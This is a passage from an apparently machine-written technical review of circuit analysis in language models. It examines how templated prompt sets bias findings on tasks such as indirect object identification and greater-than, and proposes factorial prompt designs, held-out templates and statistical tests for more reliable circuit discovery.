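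Wu and colleagues are right that no finite set of templates can rule out an exception, but an unlimited number of templates could still need only a limited number of circuits. Their clearest example has two groups, and in Franco and colleagues' study, all 15 IOI templates fell into two clusters in GPT-2 small, by name order. If new templates usually fell into known groups, a handful of circuits might cover the task well enough for most purposes. Wu and colleagues don't report how often a new template needs a new circuit, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

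Franco et al. and Rai et al. prefer to look for one circuit per group of similar prompts. The large two-way failures and the steady decline in transfer along the list of boxes support this view. However, it is difficult to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Rai et al.'s automatic grouping separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs but was not consistently better than random grouping on the others.

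The number of circuits a model uses for a task can depend on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each type, Sun scored every edge of Gemma 2 2B, then compared the edge rankings across types. With a required correlation of 0.6, the types formed about five families, such as problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. A cutoff of 0.4 put all the types in one family, and a cutoff close to 1 put each type in its own family. All three groupings are accurate, so none gives the only correct count of the model's addition circuits.

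Sun's families have some connection to how well the model performs. Gemma was right on 70% of problems that added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but on only 47% when the two-digit number came first. A model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition should do equally well on both. This gap in accuracy is better evidence of a real difference than the rankings alone. Some of the other comparisons are doubtful because the model could hardly do the problems. It got only 3% right when adding a six-digit number to an eight-digit one, so it is unclear what a circuit for those problems would explain.

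Makou and colleagues offer the third interpretation, that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable versions of the same computation. They compare this to *degeneracy* in biology, where different structures can perform the same function. Their own evidence comes from changing how common the words in a prompt were, a much smaller change than a new template. The addition results extend the interpretation to different wordings, and the mixed circuit shows that a search can replace more than half of a circuit's edges without harm. But interchangeable circuits should work on each other's prompts, so this interpretation can't explain a fall to 0.27 on the eighth box.

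The three views conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different measurements.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The search result depends on the template | Lower edge overlap between templates than between repeated searches on one template | The extra or missing edges may not matter |
| A circuit is good enough for another template | Transfer, with a faithfulness close to 1 | The circuit may contain two mechanisms |
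| Two templates need different components | Failure to transfer in both directions | One of the searches may have missed important edges |
| The model does the same thing on both templates | Patching signals from one template into the other | The two may share a signal but differ elsewhere |

Wu and colleagues' main evidence is of the first kind. It shows that the selected edges depend on the template, but not that the model needs a different circuit for each group. Makou and colleagues' transfer results support the second claim. Rai and colleagues' transfer results support the second claim for some pairs and the third for a few.

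The name orders of the IOI task show why the fourth claim needs its own evidence. In GPT-2 small, the edges found on BABA prompts also work on ABBA prompts, so one circuit seems to be enough when judged by transfer. But Franco and colleagues found that a name mover receives very different signals in the two cases. Keeping an edge in a circuit keeps everything that passes along it, so the same edges can carry one signal in BABA prompts and another in ABBA prompts. Neither overlap nor transfer would show this difference.

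## Do the findings hold for other tasks and for ordinary text?

Components in a circuit usually have a function outside the templated prompts too, but it often differs somewhat from the one researchers identified there. For example, one of the indirect object circuit's negative name movers suppresses many kinds of words, not only names. In other cases, the label overstates what the circuit does. A "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small also produces larger numbers when the sentence calls for smaller ones.

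### One neuron with several apparent meanings

An early warning came from a study of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that reads a whole sentence at once. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what single neurons in the model's last layer respond to. For each neuron, they found the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most and looked for something they had in common.

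The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Any one of these datasets would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron that the others contradicted. Across four datasets, 25 randomly chosen neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

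Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which each cover a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations. BERT also represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a topic. Random directions produced a pattern 82% of the time and neurons 80%, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random.

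Circuit researchers usually have better evidence than this because they also use patching. But they generally base their description of what a component does on a single prompt set, and fifteen sentence frames cover a much narrower range of English than Quora or Wikipedia.

One precaution is to draw examples from several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports that the prompts that most activated each neuron studied came from at least two of the Pile's collections. This makes the illusion less likely, though two collections could still resemble each other.

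### A negative name mover on ordinary text

The two negative name movers in the indirect object circuit are strange because they lower the score of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

They found that the head mostly prevents indiscriminate copying. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In an indirect object prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also already appeared, so the head lowers its score too. In the templates for this task, copying is correct and the word to copy is always a name. Together, these two regularities made a general mechanism look specific to names.

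The evidence comes from text, the head's weights and an ablation. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample fit this description. They then calculated from the weights how the head changes token scores when it attends to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

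For the ablation, they removed everything from the head except copy suppression. The restricted head could use only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and could only lower the scores of those tokens. They scored it with

effect explained = 1 − D(restricted head) / D(ablated head)

where D measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. If ablating the head moved them by 0.100 and restricting it moved them by 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's effect. The measured figure was 76.9%.

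That figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of what it does. The head could also have a smaller second function, and the researchers don't explain when it suppresses strongly and when weakly. Still, few descriptions of a language model component have been tested so broadly. The head also ranked first in GPT-2 small for suppressing words in repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no grammar and don't describe people.

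The broader description helps explain results on the original task. Removing the name movers does surprisingly little damage, partly because the negative heads then have no strong prediction to suppress. In one experiment, this effect accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation for the removal. Copy suppression may also explain why the negative name movers shifted towards the park's name in the "Mary Park" prompts. A head that attends to earlier copies of the predicted word could attend to both copies of "Mary", whether each one names a person or a park.

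### Heads with unrelated jobs

Head 10.7 has one broad function, which may be unusual. Kissane and colleagues used their sparse autoencoders to examine the ten features most closely tied by the weights to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

They checked one case, head 10.2, without autoencoders. Its features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text (the "8" in "Image 2/8" and later "Image 5/8") and also helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of some web links. The researchers wrote a set of prompts for each job and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 did the most damage on both sets. A study that used only one set could have described one of the head's jobs accurately and missed the other, unrelated one.

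The 90% figure is a rough estimate because it depends on human judgment about a few features per head, and a single general job can look like several unrelated ones. For instance, a head that suppresses any repeated word could have ten features about ten different words. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed such patterns.

Heads with the same label can also differ in ways that a template hides. Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in layer 5 on random sequences in which one or more tokens repeated. Head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence, even when only one token repeated. Head 5.1 gave that token less than 0.3, but more than 0.7 once two or more tokens in a row had repeated. The same difference appeared in ordinary text: when they shortened long repetitions to a single token, head 5.1's attention fell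 from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

In the indirect object templates, the repeated part is usually one short name. These prompts are well suited to finding a head like 5.5, but could make a head like 5.1 look unimportant. Repeating a full name such as "John Smith" might make 5.1 look more important.

### Names and colors

If a circuit's parts are general, they should also appear in circuits for other tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. They first found a similar indirect object circuit there, then looked for one for a task about colored objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's color.

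This task doesn't involve people or giving, yet 25 of the 32 heads found in either circuit were in both. The shared heads included the mover heads, which copied colors in this task, so "name mover" is too narrow a label for them.

Although the two tasks are worded differently, both repeat a word and require the model to copy one of several earlier words. In the indirect object task, the model has to avoid the repeated name, whereas in the color task it can use the repeated "pencil" to find the right color. Accordingly, the color circuit lacks the three inhibition heads and the negative mover of the indirect object circuit. Instead, it has three other heads that bring information about the object in question to the last token.

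GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the color prompts right, although it always chose one of the three colors in the question. The inhibition heads were active but didn't single out the wrong colors. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colors, and accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The higher accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had to specify which colors were wrong, which is the hard part of the solution. S2 hacking has the same limitation. Further along in the model, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7 percentage points, which is better evidence. The indirect object account predicts this drop, so the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads seems to work the same way in both tasks.

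Other comparisons found much less reuse. In GPT-2 Medium, the indirect object circuit included only 3 of the 18 components in a circuit for comparing years and 4 of the 16 in a circuit for naming capital cities. In the largest GPT-2, the ten most important heads for the color task and the ten most important for the indirect object task did not overlap, but four of the ten indirect object heads acted as mover heads in both tasks. So it may be safer to expect another task to use the same kinds of heads than the same individual heads.

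### Heads that only look right

A more recent study of larger models shows that the kinds of heads are also difficult to carry over. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. For example, candidate name movers were heads that attended from the last token to the indirect object more than to the subject. Xu then ablated the top five candidates together and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers, averaged over ten draws.

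The table shows how much each ablation changed the share of indirect object prompts in which the right name was the top prediction (in percentage points).

| Model | Name-mover pattern | Random heads, same layers | S-inhibition pattern | Random heads, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | +7 | +2.7 | −33 | −4.4 |
| OLMo 1B | −17 | −9.6 | −32 | −6.6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −18 | −0.5 | +1 | −10.6 |

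In Pythia, removing the heads that looked like name movers did no harm, while removing a group of previous-token heads caused the largest drop, 82 points. In OLMo, removing the apparent name movers did some harm, but the difference from removing random heads (7.4 points) was smaller than the standard deviation between random draws (8.8 points). They clearly mattered more than their neighbors only in OLMoE.

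The result also depends on the measure. In OLMoE, ablating the heads with the S-inhibition pattern left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads contribute a great deal to the choice between the two names, but a researcher who looked only at the top prediction would have dismissed them.

The most striking mismatch between what heads attended to and how they affected accuracy came from another task, with prompts such as "Ann lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Ann lives in". Xu picked the five heads in Pythia that attended most strongly to the right city. Ablating all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and ablating any one of them raised it by at least 13 points. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of a prompt, and Xu suggests that this interfered with the task.

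These results are good evidence against inferring a head's function from where it attends. They are weaker evidence about how each model performs these tasks in general, because Xu used only one sentence frame per task. A different frame might make other heads important in the same model.

### A circuit for larger numbers

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. They varied the noun (120 options), the century and the year. They left out years that form a single token, such as 1700, because the model would not normally produce the last two digits of those years separately.

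In the circuit, attention heads carry the start year to the last token, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. When everything outside the circuit was ablated, the model kept 89.5% of its performance.

In all these prompts, the right answer is larger than the number just given. A model that always continued a range upwards would do as well as one that worked out which comparison the sentence required. The reference prompts can't distinguish these two models, because they only change the last two digits of the start year to 01. Both versions of the prompt contain "lasted from" and "to", so whatever leads the model to expect a larger number may cancel out when the two versions are compared.

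Hanna and colleagues therefore tried other prompts. The examples below use 32 as the number to compare.

| Prompt | Suitable answer | What GPT-2 small favored | Role of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | above 32 | above 32 | recovers 98.8% of performance |
| The price of that watch ranges from $1732 to $17 | above 32 | above 32 | recovers 88.9% |
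| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | above 32 | above 32 | recovers 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | below 32 | above 32 | active, wrong answer |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | below 32 | above 32 | active, wrong answer |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | above 32 | 32 itself | other components take over |

The circuit transfers well to the first two prompts. For the list of years, adding one MLP and two heads to the circuit raised recovery to 90.3%.

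On the reversed dates and the BC years, GPT-2 small uses the same circuit, and the circuit explains its mistakes, so the finding still holds as an account of the model's behavior. But the name "greater-than" suggests that the model recognizes when a larger number is needed, and on these prompts it doesn't. On the last prompt, a larger number is needed and the model doesn't use the circuit. The researchers place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability, and they describe these further tests as mainly qualitative.

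Later checks have mostly used prompts whose right answer is a larger number. Paraphrasing the prompts changed few of the circuit's edges in a Llama model, but the paraphrases still called for a larger number. Xu tested the three larger models on the original kind of sentence, and all of them were right 99.6% of the time. Even with a single template, though, findings can differ between models. Ablating the five heads that attended most to the start year lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 percentage points but OLMo's by only about 1, although OLMo's preference for later years did weaken.

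### The second answer or the letter B

Multiple-choice questions normally label their answers A, B, C and D, in that order, so a model could identify the second answer either by its position or by its letter, B.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They used questions from six subjects on which the model did well. Patching 45 heads and MLPs recovered most of its performance. These components included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and copy it.

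The researchers reduced the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions each without losing performance on the original questions. They guessed that the remaining signal meant "Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts and checking whether the signal still worked.

Replacing the line breaks with periods or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the introduction, which described a knowledgeable AI. Replacing the labels A to D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, did make a difference. The signal then recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the probability the model gave to the right label. So the signal seems to carry some information about position in the list and some that is specific to the letters A to D.

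The correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing when the labels were 1 to 4, but this result is less informative because Chinchilla did badly with those labels.

Lieberum and colleagues found largely the same components on artificial questions that required matching a word to one of the options but no knowledge of any subject. This is some evidence that the circuit isn't tied to particular subjects, though these questions also used the letters A to D. The researchers limit their account to the kind of prompt they tested and say they have no evidence about what the heads do in ordinary text.

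### Recalling a fact or guessing from a name

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned about the author, or because the name sounds Swedish. Yet researchers studying factual recall usually start from prompts that a model completes correctly, and assume that a correct answer means the model has learned the fact.

Meng and colleagues (2022) concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts when they process the last token of the subject. Their evidence came from 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, completed correctly. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) inspected these prompts in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* and judged that the model probably relied on a superficial cue in 510 of them. In 365, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the fact.

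There were three kinds of cues. The answer could overlap with the subject's name, a person's name could suggest a country, or the template's own wording could favor one answer regardless of the subject, as when "was born in" makes "London" likely.

Saynova and colleagues then built new prompt sets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, grouping the prompts by how the model arrives at its answer.

| Group | How the researchers selected the prompts |
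|---|---|
| Recall | correct answer, stable across paraphrases, well-known subject, no detected cue |
| Cue | invented person, answer stable across paraphrases, one detected cue |
| Guess | answer of the right type, but not stable across paraphrases |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentence whose next word is not a name or number |

"Stable" meant the answer was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. The invented people are a good solution because the model can't have memorized anything about them.

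The researchers applied *causal tracing*, the method behind the 2022 conclusion. It disrupts the model's representation of the subject, then restores the original activation at one place at a time to find where this recovers the answer. For recalled facts, the results again pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. For guesses and cues, MLPs in the later layers at the last token were critical. The 2022 conclusion therefore held for the cases it was meant to describe, but the original prompts had mixed in cases that work differently.

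The middle layers were also important for ordinary text, so their importance alone does not show that the model is recalling a fact. However, a second method, blocking attention between chosen positions, gave different results for recall and ordinary text.

The new groups are also confounded. The recall group uses well-known people and the cue group uses invented ones, so the groups differ in how familiar the names are as well as in how the model reaches its answer. Comparing well-known and obscure real people whose names suggest the right country equally strongly would help to separate these two differences.

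## How can a prompt set be built to avoid these problems?

Every prompt set has regularities, but researchers can choose which ones, vary them separately and report how the results change. The procedure below does this for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, combining steps from the studies already discussed with a standard statistical method for testing several factors at once. Nobody seems to have carried out the whole procedure on this task.

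### State which sentences the claim covers

The first step is to describe the sentences the claim is about, before writing any templates. For this task, the description could be "English sentences that name two people and then say that one of them gives something to the other, cut off after the word 'to'". The right answer is the recipient's name.

This description settles some awkward cases in advance. If both names repeat, the recipient is still the right answer, whereas a rule that removes duplicated names would leave no answer. Prompts ending in "John was given a drink by" fall outside the description because the answer is the giver. Two of the 15 original templates also fall outside it because the subject says something instead of giving something. Researchers could widen the description to include these templates or drop them, but they should decide before they see any results.

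The description of a prompt set should also cover sentences that the model completes incorrectly, because filtering by correctness can remove nearly every prompt with a particular filler, such as "the keys". It is safer to keep the model's mistakes as a separate group and report how many there are for each kind of prompt.

### List what could vary

Earlier experiments suggest at least seven factors to vary. The table gives two levels of each factor for a first experiment and the number of levels a more thorough experiment might use.

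| Factor | First level | Second level | Levels in a thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name order | indirect object first | subject first | 2 |
| Connecting word | and | alongside | 7 |
| Which names repeat | subject only | both | 3 |
| Gender of the pair | same | mixed | 4 |
| Frequency of the names | common | less common | 4 |
| Object | a drink | a kiss | 8 |
| Distance between S1 and S2 | short | long | 3 |

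Some of these factors change together unless the prompts are designed to vary them separately. In the usual sentence, the two mentions of the subject are 6 tokens apart in ABBA order and 8 in BABA order, so comparing the orders also compares different distances. Adding "Mary was happy" to repeat the indirect object also increases the distance.

These two prompts avoid both problems:

- On Monday, Mary and John went to the big old shop near the station. Mary was happy. John gave a drink to
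- On Monday, Mary and Alice went to the shop near the station. Everyone was happy. Mary gave a kiss to

The subject's two mentions are 15 tokens apart in every prompt. The words "big old" offset the difference in distance caused by name order, and "Everyone was happy" is as long as a sentence about Mary but doesn't repeat a name. However, the extra adjectives now appear consistently in the ABBA prompts, so they should differ between templates.

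Running the intact model on all these variants takes little compute and shows which factors affect its answers, but not which affect the mechanism. Rai and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's accuracy at 98.8% on ABBA prompts and 99.6% on BABA prompts, even though a name mover receives very different signals in the two orders. Accuracy fell to 68.4% with an extra sentence about the indirect object and 60.8% with three people, so a circuit found on those prompts may partly explain the model's mistakes.

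### Cross the factors

A prompt set that includes every combination of seven factors with two levels each has 2⁷ = 128 kinds of prompt, or *cells*. Suppose each cell uses 12 templates and five pairs of names, with each pair in both roles, so that Mary gives to John as often as John gives to Mary. This makes 120 prompts per cell and 15,360 in total. Using all the levels in the last column would give 2 × 7 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 16,128 cells and more than 1.9 million prompts.

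A *fractional factorial design* uses only some of the cells, chosen so that the factors stay balanced. The following eight cells are a start.

| Cell | Order | Connecting word | Repeats | Gender | Names | Object | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IO first | and | subject | mixed | less common | kiss | short |
| 2 | subject first | and | subject | same | common | kiss | long |
| 3 | IO first | alongside | subject | same | less common | drink | long |
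| 4 | subject first | alongside | subject | mixed | common | drink | short |
| 5 | IO first | and | both | mixed | common | drink | long |
| 6 | subject first | and | both | same | less common | drink | short |
| 7 | IO first | alongside | both | same | common | kiss | short |
| 8 | subject first | alongside | both | mixed | less common | kiss | long |

Each level appears in four cells, and each combination of levels from any two factors appears in two. To estimate the effect of gender on the logit difference, for instance, researchers can subtract the average of the four same-gender cells from the average of the four mixed-gender cells. The other factors are balanced between the two groups.

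Eight cells are not quite enough, because the mixed-gender pairs appear only with "and" in ABBA order or with "alongside" in BABA order. If changing the connecting word mattered more in one order than in the other, the result would look like an effect of gender. Adding eight more cells, each reversing every level of an original cell, solves this problem. The reverse of cell 1 has the subject first, "alongside", both names repeated, a same-gender pair, common names, a drink and a long distance. The 16 cells need 1,920 prompts, an eighth of the full number.

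Using only 16 cells gives less information about how factors combine. The interaction between connecting word and name order can't be distinguished from two others, repetition with distance and name frequency with object. Separating every such pair takes 64 cells in a standard design of this kind. The 16 cells do separate two interactions that earlier results make plausible from each other, order with connecting word and gender with a romantic object. A researcher who found a large effect for either could then test all four combinations of its two factors while holding everything else fixed.

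### Change one thing at a time in the reference prompts

Varying the original prompts doesn't help if the reference prompts vary in the same way, because whatever the two prompts in a pair share still cancels out. Each factor under study therefore needs a reference prompt that changes it. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the reference prompts could include the following.

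| Change in the reference prompt | What differs |
|---|---|
| second "John" becomes "Mary" | which name repeats |
| second "John" becomes "Paul" | whether a name repeats |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | the connecting word |
| "Mary and John" becomes "John and Mary" | the order of the names |
| "Mary" becomes "Alice" | the recipient's name |
| "Mary" becomes "Peter" | the recipient's name and gender |
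| "a drink" becomes "a kiss" | the object |

Changing a name's gender also changes the name, so isolating the effect of gender takes two comparisons. If replacing "Mary" with "Peter" has a larger effect than replacing it with "Alice", and the same holds for many other names, the extra effect probably comes from gender.

Most studies use only one kind of reference prompt. Zhang and colleagues keep the template and put in three different names, while Rai and colleagues usually replace only the second mention of the subject. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark provides eight altered versions of every indirect object prompt, but it scores circuits using only the version with three different names. The benchmark therefore already contains some of the data for a more thorough test, but the three transformations it takes from Wang and colleagues change only the names, not words such as "and".

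Seth and colleagues recommend *answer-changing* reference prompts for finding a circuit and use *answer-preserving* ones, such as paraphrases, to test whether the circuit is robust. Their software, CircuitKIT, warns against using answer-preserving prompts in a search because the model gives the same answer to the original and reference prompts, leaving little difference for the search to trace.

This is sensible for finding the main circuit but too strict for finding confounds. Changing "and" to "alongside" preserves the right answer, yet patching in two layers' outputs from the altered prompt removed more than half of their contribution. For such pairs, researchers should report the change in the logit difference itself, because the usual faithfulness score is unreliable when the model does about equally well on both prompts.

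### Hold out whole templates

Researchers who find and test a circuit on the same templates can't tell whether the circuit depends on the wording, even if they change the names and objects. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* therefore used two templates for training and a third, with new names, objects and places, for testing. But all three templates begin with "Then", join the names with "and" and end in "to", so a method that depended on any of these words could still pass the test.

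The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues divides 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four non-overlapping groups. Each group supplies the prompts for one split (training, validation, public test or private test). The benchmark's description gives 10,000 prompts per split, or 40,000 in total, but its table of sizes lists only 1,000 for each test split.

Researchers also can't see the private test's prompts, which makes it hard to adjust a method until it happens to do well on them. They can use the test only by uploading their circuits for scoring, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark. The test still shares some regularities with the training data. Every name is a single token in all the models tested, and every template contains "and". A high score is good evidence that a circuit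 works with new fillers and new frames of the same general kind.

*Beyond Patching* uses 15 paraphrases of each indirect object prompt, but the prompts come from only seven base templates. All the paraphrases of one base template belong on the same side of the split, since otherwise the test includes rewordings of sentences used in the search.

In the worked example, researchers could find a circuit on eight templates (1,280 prompts) and test it on the other four (640 prompts), then find a circuit on those four and test it on the eight. They should also divide the prompts by factor. For example, they could find one circuit on "and" prompts and another on "alongside" prompts, then test each on both. Testing in only one direction could miss a failure, since the most common result in Rai and colleagues' comparisons was that circuits transferred in one direction but not the other.

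Four held-out templates are too few for a general claim. A circuit that works on a random sample of four could still fail on up to 53% of possible templates (at 95% confidence). Repeating the search three times, with a different four held out each time, tests all 12 templates and lowers this limit to roughly 22% if none fail. Hand-written templates aren't a random sample, so even these limits are too low.

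### Check the prompts before searching

CircuitKIT automates some of the routine work. A user provides a table of data and writes templates for the original and reference prompts, with slots that refer to the table's columns. The program fills the slots and compares the token lengths of the two prompts in each pair. By default it drops pairs whose lengths differ, because EAP and EAP-IG subtract activations position by position. It can also add neutral tokens to the reference prompt.

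Before the search, the software runs eight main checks on datasets that it loads automatically and grades the data green, yellow or red. The checks include whether each answer is a single token, the model is right often enough, the logit difference is large enough, the answers are balanced and any pairs are duplicates. Yellow means the search may be noisy, and red means the data are unsuitable.

These checks can prevent a good deal of wasted computation, but none of the ones Seth and colleagues name is designed to detect a word that every prompt shares, so the original indirect object prompts could well be graded green. Dropping pairs of unequal length can even create a confound. Rare names more often have several tokens, so the remaining prompts will contain more common names than the researcher intended. Reporting how many prompts the filter removed from each cell would reveal this. Adding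 tokens instead keeps those prompts but changes the distances between words.

CircuitKIT also measures how well a circuit transfers, by dividing its score on new prompts by its score on the original ones. The built-in pairing for the indirect object task uses new prompts that mention the indirect object twice. For the circuit that Nainani and colleagues tested on such prompts, the default ratio would be 2.722 / 3.119 = 0.87, which looks like good transfer. Expressing each score as a fraction of the full model's score on the same prompts changes the ratio to 1.29 / 0.90 = 1.43. Neither ratio makes clear that the circuit fails to capture the model's difficulty with the new prompts. The circuit's two scores, shown with the full model's, are more informative than a ratio.

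### Report each factor and the worst cases

For each level of each factor, researchers should report the logit difference of the model and of the circuit, along with the average absolute gap between the two on individual prompts. A single average over all 16 cells would hide much of the variation the cells were built to reveal. Researchers should also name the cells and fillers where the gap is largest. With this many comparisons, the largest gap will be partly due to chance, so they should test it again on new prompts before trying to explain it.

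Studying rare model errors requires a larger prompt set. Zhang and colleagues left two tasks out of their error study because the public test data contained only seven errors on one and five on the other. At the error rate in their indirect object data, a model would make only five or six errors on the 640 test prompts in the worked example. A study of errors would have to add difficult prompts, such as those with Lisa and Katie, and report the results on them separately.

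There are two kinds of uncertainty to report, and they require different calculations. The first is how much a fixed circuit's score depends on the test prompts, which Rai and colleagues measured with their noise floor. They compared the circuit's faithfulness on 2,000 pairs of random samples of its test prompts and took the 95th percentile of the differences. The second is how much the circuit itself depends on the prompts used to find it, which Méloux and colleagues measured with their bootstrap. They recommend reporting the resulting circuits' average edge overlap and the variation in how often the circuits' predictions differ from the model's. They also recommend repeating the search with other settings and reference prompts.

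Prompts from the same template resemble one another, so resampling individual prompts makes the results look more certain than they are. The 640 test prompts use only four templates, with 160 prompts each. If differences between templates account for a tenth of the variance in the circuit's error, the prompts provide about as much information as 640 / (1 + 159 × 0.1) ≈ 38 independent ones. Resampling whole templates gives a confidence interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but it needs many more than four templates to work well. Adding a template therefore usually helps more than adding another hundred pairs of names.

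### Statistical tests of a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal tests, three of them deliberately strict, of whether a circuit has the properties researchers usually want.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. In their experiments, any share between 40% and 60% was acceptable.
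- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an unnecessary one. To estimate the effect of an unnecessary edge, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its new edges.

The indirect object and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the first and about 50% from the second with little loss of faithfulness. Two artificial circuits, which the researchers had built into the models and so knew to be correct, passed all three tests. A small induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality.

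Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges, so it isn't an arbitrary selection. Ablating it also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. But when the replacement values came from reference prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from ablating it.

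The strict tests can help with confounds if researchers run each one on the right prompts. In the earlier example, the model uses two cues, repetition and name order. A circuit with only the repetition cue always scores 2, while the model scores 3 on BABA prompts and 1 on ABBA prompts. On a balanced prompt set, the circuit scores higher than the model on exactly half of the prompts, so it passes the equivalence test, but it fails that test when the researcher tests either name order separately. It also fails the independence test on the balanced set, because the score of the part of the model left after ablation is still correlated with the full model's score (1 when the full model scores 3, and −1 when it scores 1).

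The equivalence test also doesn't measure how close a circuit's scores are to the model's. A circuit that scored 0.01 higher than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the others would pass. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no clear violation, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real violation. They also used the original prompts and ablations for each circuit, so their results don't show how the circuits would do on new templates.

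### Group the prompts before averaging

A more varied prompt set doesn't by itself produce a more general circuit. Rai and colleagues' mixing experiment showed that prompts from two unrelated tasks can yield one circuit that is faithful to both. A balanced set of 16 cells could likewise yield one circuit that combines several mechanisms for one task, and testing on held-out templates wouldn't reveal this if the model used the same mechanisms on those templates.

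Their solution, *data-driven circuit discovery* (DCD), adds one step to the usual search. It divides the prompts into groups that the model seems to process in similar ways, then finds a circuit for each group. The version they tested works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately on every prompt, usually with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. If five edges score 60, 30, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three are enough. Mark these edges as 1 and all others as 0.
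3. Compress each prompt's list of ones and zeros, which has tens of thousands of entries for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama-3.1-8B, into 20 numbers. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Choose the number of groups and sort the prompts with *k-means*, a method that places each prompt in the group with the nearest average.
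5. Average the edge scores within each group and select a circuit from each average in the usual way.

The grouping method does not use task or variant labels. When Rai and colleagues mixed several tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method made four groups of indirect object prompts and three of sequence-completion prompts. Each circuit was faithful mainly to prompts from its own task. Circuits found on random groups of the same sizes did not show this pattern.

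Within a single task, the results were more mixed. In GPT-2 small, prompts with names and prompts with letters fell into separate groups without error. All 99 prompts with three people formed their own group. Most ABBA prompts fell into one group and most BABA prompts into another, which fits the other evidence about name order in this model. In Llama and Qwen, ABBA and BABA prompts shared a group.

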